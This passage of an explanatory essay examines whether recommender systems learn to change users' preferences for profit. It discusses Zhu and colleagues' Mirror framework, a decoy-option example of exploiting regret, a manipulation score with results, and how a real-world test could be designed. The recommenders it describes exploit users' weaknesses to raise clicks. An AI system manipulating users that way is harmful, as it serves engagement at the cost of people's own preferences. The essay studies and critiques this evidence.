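Retraining can reward changes to users' preferences even when the objective is short-sighted. In the typical system Zhu and colleagues describe, the platform logs users' responses and uses them to improve every stage, from finding candidate items to ordering the final list. Some companies and researchers also use offline reinforcement learning, which plans ahead but learns only from stored records, because testing random recommendations on live users can annoy them and lose revenue. Either way, a new model can learn to repeat the recommendations that changed earlier users'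 preferences, as the model fitted to pooled logs did with panda posts.

The live tests that companies use to choose between versions can reward such changes too. Zeng and colleagues ran a live test with an unnamed video platform that had more than 380 million daily users by 2023. For eight days in January 2021, 10% of users received no recommendations from a small set of very popular creators, and another 10% served as a control group. The first group watched 1.34% less video than the control group but uploaded 2.71% more videos.

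This shows that recommendations affect more than people's reactions to the items on the screen. It doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed, since people might watch less because the remaining videos were worse. Gauthier and colleagues also cite studies that found little evidence of filter bubbles on YouTube, but evidence about what a recommender shows people doesn't establish whether it changes what they want.

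Such tests are large enough for a company to select for effects that academics can't detect. The smallest effect an experiment can detect shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of participants. Piccardi and colleagues' larger experiment had roughly 360 people in each half, so a platform with ten million people in each group could detect a difference about 170 times smaller. Even a slight gain in engagement from changing users could therefore decide which version wins, though nobody running the test would know why.

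### Better understanding or exploitation

When a new algorithm gets more clicks, it may be better at identifying what users want, or it may be exploiting their weaknesses. The Mirror framework of Zhu and colleagues is meant to distinguish the two. They define a recommender as manipulating a user if her preferences change while she uses it and the change increases the platform's revenue, for instance through more clicks. They deliberately don't require that the system change her preferences in order to raise revenue, because they think the harm is the same either way.

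Some of the exploitation they study doesn't need a lasting change in taste. In one test, a simulated traveler chooses between a fast option that takes 0.1 units of time and costs 0.8, and a cheap option that takes 0.8 and costs 0.2. She originally prefers the fast one because its time and cost add up to 0.9, while the cheap one's add up to 1.0. When the options appear in a list, however, she tries to avoid regret. An option's regret is the total amount by which it is worse than each alternative in time and in cost. With only these two listed, the fast option has a regret of 0.6 and the cheap one 0.7, so she leans toward the fast one.

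Suppose the list also includes a decoy that takes 1.0 and costs 0.4, so it is slower and more expensive than the cheap option. The cheap option's regret stays at 0.7. The fast option's regret rises to 1.0 because the decoy also costs less than the fast option, and the traveler now leans toward the cheap option. A ranking algorithm that places the cheap option and its decoy at the top of the list gets more clicks overall, but a smaller share of them go to her original favorite.

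To measure this, Zhu and colleagues compare each ranking with one that follows the user's initial preferences. Their manipulation score is

exp( max{(F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F), 0} + max{(C − C₀)/(C + C₀), 0} )

Here C is the click rate and F is the share of clicks that go to the user's original favorites. C₀ and F₀ are the same quantities for the ranking that follows the user's initial preferences. A score of 1 means no manipulation, and the score rises when the favorites get a smaller share of clicks or when the click rate increases.

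They then replaced the hand-written simulated traveler with a model of user behavior fitted to logs of real web searches. They trained the algorithms on equal shares of records from the most and least manipulative rankings.

| Ranking method | Click rate | Share of clicks on favorites | Manipulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows initial preferences | 19.6% | 83.8% | 1.00 |
| DeepFM | 20.1% | 74.7% | 1.12 |
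| LambdaFM | 20.1% | 71.9% | 1.15 |
| SetRank | 20.3% | 72.9% | 1.14 |
| Always picks the order with the most clicks | 23.2% | 55.0% | 1.38 |

SetRank models how the items in a list affect one another, while DeepFM scores each item separately. Zhu and colleagues emphasize that SetRank gets more clicks and sends fewer of them to favorites, but the differences are only 0.2 and 1.7 percentage points. The last row is more worrying because it shows how much an algorithm could gain by fully exploiting these users.

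A high score can also reflect poor recommendations rather than exploitation, because a ranking that puts favorites in the wrong place gets a higher score even if the platform gains nothing. LambdaFM has the highest score of the three trained algorithms, although it gets slightly fewer clicks than SetRank.

Another test simulated players over several rounds, using a model fitted to the behavior of people who played games from the Chinese company NetEase. Preference shift ranged from 0, for the same favorites in the same order, to 1, for no favorites in common. The BERT4Rec algorithm got clicks on 45.7% of items when it used only the player's initial history. When it also used recent clicks, the rate rose to 49.5%, the share of clicks on original favorites fell from 69.5% to 61.1%, and the preference shift rose from 0.756 to 0.769. But the shift was already 0.650 under a recommender that always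 followed the player's initial preferences. Most of the shift in this simulation would therefore have occurred even under a recommender with no incentive to change preferences.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that real users can be "heavily manipulated", but their experiments don't support this because every user in them was simulated. Fitting a model to real clicks makes its behavior more realistic, but it doesn't measure the real person's preferences. The initial preferences come from the model's responses to single items, which are very different from the data it learned from, because real search pages list many results.

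The experiments also don't show that any algorithm caused a shift because the shift improved its performance. The adaptation test would require changing how players react, but giving BERT4Rec recent clicks changes only the information it has about a player.

### What a direct test would need

A test on real people would have to change the recommender's training, because nobody can make a real platform's users immune to influence. A company could train two versions of its recommender on the same data, one as usual and one with no credit for effects that come from changing users. It would then randomly assign people to the two versions and see whether their preferences shifted more under the usual training, and whether those shifts raised the score that the training rewards.

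The researchers would have to measure preferences separately from clicks. Before the test, at the end, and again some weeks later, they could ask people what they want to see and let them choose freely from an unranked selection. Otherwise, they couldn't distinguish a user whose taste has changed from one who is now being shown what she always liked.

Removing the credit for changing preferences without changing anything else would be the hardest part. Shortening the planning horizon would be simple, but it would also remove the reason to avoid clickbait, so the two versions would differ in quality as well as in their incentive to change people. A path-specific score would be more precise, but it depends on assumptions that no experiment can check. The researchers could partly address this by checking the direction of the shifts. If the usual training moved people toward tastes that bring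 more engagement, even when those tastes were unpopular at first, better service would be a less likely explanation.

Such a test does not have to expose anyone to a more manipulative system than the one already running. For similar ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it.

It would also need more people than the study by Piccardi and colleagues. Their larger experiment had 727 participants and could only just detect a shift of about 2 degrees. A difference between two versions of the same recommender might be a quarter of that size, and detecting it would take 16 times as many people, or about 12,000. That is not an impractical number, since Meta's election studies were larger.

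Limited access to data is a bigger obstacle. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examines whether Amazon's book recommender made it harder over time for people to change their preferences, as one would expect if the company profited from predictable customers. But outsiders have only a biased fraction of the data that the recommender uses. Even if the data clearly showed that preferences became harder to change, the cause would remain uncertain, because a recommender that got better at finding books in a reader's favorite genre could have the same effect.

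Browser extensions let researchers run experiments without a platform's permission, but they can only rearrange what the platform's algorithm has already chosen, not change how the company trains it. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics notes in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) that causal tests of a platform's features generally need its cooperation, which is rare. Meta cooperated in 2020 and could not block the results. But Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, praised the studies' rigor while saying that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Testing the training itself would require more from a company, which would have to build a second recommender and probably accept less engagement from everyone who used it.
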